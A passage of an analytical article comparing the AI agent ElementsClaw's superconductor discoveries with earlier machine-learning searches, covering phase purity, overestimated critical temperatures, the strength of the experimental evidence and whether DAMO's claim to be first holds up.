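| Gibson and colleagues | 2 | Be2Hf2Nb | 14.9 K | 3.18 K |
| | | Be2HfNb2 | 7.5 K | 4.24 K |
| Prakash and colleagues | 18 | Nine samples, mostly not the intended crystals | 6.9–19.6 K | 4.8–9.7 K |
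| Lesser and colleagues | 1 | PtPb3Bi | 2.93 K | 2.98 K |
| Albu Mustaf and colleagues | 2 | YRu3B2 | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| | | LuRu3B2 | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |
| Li and colleagues | 7, plus a control | Zr3ScRe8 | above 9 K | 6.5 K |
| | | Hf21Re25 | 6.91 K | 2.5 K |

None of these searches produced a confirmed superconductor above 10 K. Albu Mustaf and colleagues note that cuprates, iron-based superconductors and MgB2 were discovered by accident. The hydrides are the main exception, since physical theory and calculation guided the search for them.

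### Did the intended crystals form?

On this point ElementsClaw does better than its closest rival. Prakash and colleagues made 18 compositions and found superconductivity above 4.2 K in nine, using a quick magnetic test in which they lowered each sample into liquid helium. But X-ray patterns showed that the predicted crystals had generally not formed. Most of the samples were random alloys with a simple cubic structure or mixtures of known phases, and in most cases known superconductors with similar ingredients could account for the signal.

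One of their samples was meant to be Re4TaZr, which has the same pattern as the Alibaba team's HfZrRe4, with tantalum in place of hafnium. The calculations put its critical temperature as high as 18.7 K. The melt instead produced ZrRe2 and a second phase, and the sample superconducted at 5.25 K. Someone who measured only the magnetism could have mistaken the sample for a new rhenium superconductor.

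The X-ray patterns of HfZrRe4 and Zr3ScRe8 show nearly a single phase, which makes the same mistake unlikely. The Alibaba team's success probably owes more to staying close to ZrRe2, a structure that readily forms, than to the agent's stricter stability limit (0.05 eV per atom above the hull, compared with 0.2 eV in the Florida search). Two of the Florida compositions were predicted to be more stable than any known competitor, but they formed random alloys too. The Florida group worked with less familiar chemistry, where the databases are more likely to lack competing phases.

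Identifying the superconducting phase was also difficult in the other projects. In the closed-loop search, the signal was strongest in samples rich in indium and nickel, but nearly pure ZrNi2In, the obvious candidate, gave only a weak signal. The paper identified a range of compositions worth exploring rather than a definite compound. Gibson and colleagues had trouble detecting impurities in their two beryllium compounds with X-rays. The resistance data suggest that a few percent of niobium may remain in one of them and that both are highly disordered.

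### Overestimates are the rule

Most of the predictions in the table are too high, often by a factor of two or more. Theorists also made overestimates before machine learning. In 2010 they predicted that an iron boride, FeB4, would superconduct at 15 to 20 K, but when another group made it three years later, its transition temperature was 2.9 K. The prediction for Hf21Re25 was off by a factor of 2.8, which is not unusual compared with these errors.

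The choice of the repulsion parameter μ* partly explains the overestimates. Gibson and colleagues raised it to 0.21 for their beryllium compounds, the value that reproduces the known critical temperature of the parent compound Be2Nb3. This change and a finer calculation lowered the prediction for Be2HfNb2 from 7.5 to 5.1 K, close to the measured 4.24 K. The prediction for Be2Hf2Nb was 9.3 K, still almost three times too high. Li and colleagues could make a similar adjustment using ZrRe2, whose critical temperature is well established.

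Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated a coupling constant λ of 0.48 for YRu3B2 and inferred 0.44 from their measurements. The two values agree well, but when coupling is this weak, even a difference that small, combined with the usual uncertainty in μ*, can change the predicted critical temperature by a factor of two or three.

PtPb3Bi is the exception, with an error of less than 2 percent. Training on measurements may have helped, since it avoids the errors of the calculations, but one close match could be luck. *New Superconductors in the PtPb3Bi Structure Type* (2026) has since extended the discovery to related compounds, so there should soon be more evidence for judging the approach.

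### How strong is the evidence elsewhere?

The Alibaba team's results should be judged against those for the two kagome compounds, YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2. Albu Mustaf and colleagues measured magnetisation, resistance and heat capacity, taking the heat capacity measurements down to 0.06 K. The shielding fractions were close to 100 percent for YRu3B2 and about 90 percent for LuRu3B2. The heat capacity jumped by 1.1γTc and 1.26γTc, not far below the ideal 1.43γTc. Albu Mustaf's team used instruments from the same manufacturer as the Alibaba team's, and had attachments that reach the lower temperatures needed to test Hf21Re25 properly.

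A group in Gdańsk, Poland, independently made YRu3B2 at almost the same time, after seeing a different machine-learning prediction that put its critical temperature at 2.1 K. *YRu3B2* (Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues, 2025) reports a critical temperature of 0.63 K from heat capacity and 0.7 K from resistance. The two laboratories' values differ by about 0.2 K, which is a lot at such a low temperature, but both found that the compound is a superconductor. None of the four rhenium compounds has a second, independent measurement.

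The Gdańsk group also tried replacing yttrium with scandium, but could replace only about 15 percent of it. That limit doesn't apply to Zr3ScRe8, which has a different structure and in which scandium is supposed to fill 25 percent of the large sites.

The kagome compounds have much lower critical temperatures than the Alibaba team's compounds and are even less useful in practice. Even so, Aalto University announced them under the headline *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026), and Zhu and Xu (2026), in *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, linked the work to the search for room-temperature superconductors. Aalto's announcement came out on 29 June, four days before DAMO's.

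### Was ElementsClaw first?

DAMO called ElementsClaw the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconducting materials, according to Chang. In 赵's article, Rong Yu, who leads DAMO's work on AI for science and is one of the paper's corresponding authors, describes the four compounds as the first superconductors found by an AI agent and verified by experiments.

If "AI agent" meant any AI system, both claims would be false. For years, laboratories had been making new superconductors picked out with computers, and in 2022 the closed-loop paper claimed the first discovery of a new superconductor guided by machine learning. That claim is debatable because the superconducting phase remained unidentified, but PtPb3Bi, the beryllium compounds and the kagome compounds also came before ElementsClaw.

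The claims are more defensible if the term covers only systems in which language models run the other tools. None of the earlier searches described here worked that way, because people designed the sequence of filters and read the literature. The same is true of *InvDesFlow* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project at Renmin University, DAMO's partner. It learned from only 105 known superconductors and generated 74 candidates with predicted critical temperatures of at least 15 K, but none were made in the laboratory. Hao Sun of Renmin co-wrote both papers.

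DAMO's first claim may well be true in this narrow sense, but it is hard to be certain because companies don't always publish their tools and "agent" has no agreed definition. The distinction is still a real one, since ElementsClaw's literature search goes beyond what the earlier projects automated.

Rong's claim is weaker because it also depends on the words "found" and "verified". Users set the filters and chose the direction of the search, so the agent had a good deal of help finding the compounds. Three of the four are reasonably well verified, although the measurements are the team's own, and Hf21Re25 shouldn't count yet. The evidence supports the claim that Zr3ScRe8, HfZrRe4 and Zr4VRe7 are the first superconductors known to have come from a search in which a language-model agent ran the tools.
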